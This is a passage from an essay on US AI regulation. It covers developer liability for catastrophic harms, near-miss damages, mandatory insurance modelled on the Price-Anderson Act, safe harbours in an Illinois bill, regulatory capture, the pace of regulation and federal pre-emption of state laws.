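Liability works best when the victim knows who caused the harm and whoever caused it can pay. Hugging Face had server logs and knew who was responsible. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, or that a terrorist could not have made a weapon without a model's help. The RAISE Act explicitly leaves developers free to argue that somebody else was responsible.

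The largest harms also exceed what any lab could pay. If an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion and the lab responsible is worth $2 trillion, the threat of a lawsuit gives its owners at most a fifth of the incentive they should have to prevent it. The threat gives them no incentive to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

To correct this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 making labs pay more for near misses. Suppose a break-in had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming that $10 trillion disaster, and the lab could never have paid $8 trillion of the damages. The expected value of that unpayable part is $800 million, which a court could add to the damages for the break-in itself. This would give labs a reason to be careful before a catastrophe, but a judge would have to guess the probability. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive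 damages should seldom be ten or more times the actual loss, and damages within that limit would be far too low when the loss is small.

#### What insurance could add

If the law required labs to buy insurance, insurers would have a financial reason to inspect them and could refuse to cover a lab that didn't monitor its tests. But insurers set prices from past losses, and nobody has a history of AI catastrophes to work from. Some American insurers asked regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests they don't yet know how to price the risk.

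Nuclear power offers a model for covering losses too large for one insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor must be insured, and after a severe accident at any of them, every operator must contribute to a shared fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. A similar AI fund would give Anthropic a financial reason to care how OpenAI runs its tests. But the act also caps the industry's liability, so the public bears the risk of larger losses. Copying the cap would weaken labs' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

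#### Should obeying the rules protect a lab from lawsuits?

Under Amodei's plan, a company that follows every safety rule would still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead free a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

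A company can fairly ask for some certainty if it follows detailed rules set by a regulator. But under the Illinois bill, a developer could write its own protocol, publish it and then escape liability for ordinary negligence. That would remove much of its incentive to write a good one.

### Captured, slow or in the way of the states?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also thinks such rules let established labs write the law and shut out newcomers. The first complaint is a little unfair, because Amodei asked in June for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The second describes a real risk, though the revenue and spending thresholds exempt most start-ups.

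Governments can also become dependent on the companies they regulate. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI and related industries brought California $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI, which is some evidence that the state will act against these companies despite the money. Dividing power between several states and a federal agency makes regulatory capture harder, because a lab would have to win over all of them.

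Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects may be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them. Until 2026, he used this to defend asking only for transparency. Slow regulation is now the more pressing problem. Illinois's first audits come almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. If METR is right that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, those months would bring about three years of progress at the old speed. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the aims in law and letting an agency update the thresholds each year.

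The remaining objection is that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies and that the federal government should replace it, which is called pre-emption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed banning state regulation of AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei objected because the ban would stop the states without putting a national policy in their place. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review.

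Hyperdimensional proposed a compromise, with national transparency rules and a three-year period when states could not pass certain kinds of AI law. Amodei would instead make federal law a minimum and let states go further in many areas. His version is better for safety, since a state can try out a measure such as Illinois's audits before Congress is ready to adopt it. Having several state laws is also less of a burden than it sounds, because the three on frontier models are so alike. All three came after the Senate's vote on the ten-year ban. If the ban had passed, the United States would probably have no law in force today written specifically for frontier AI.
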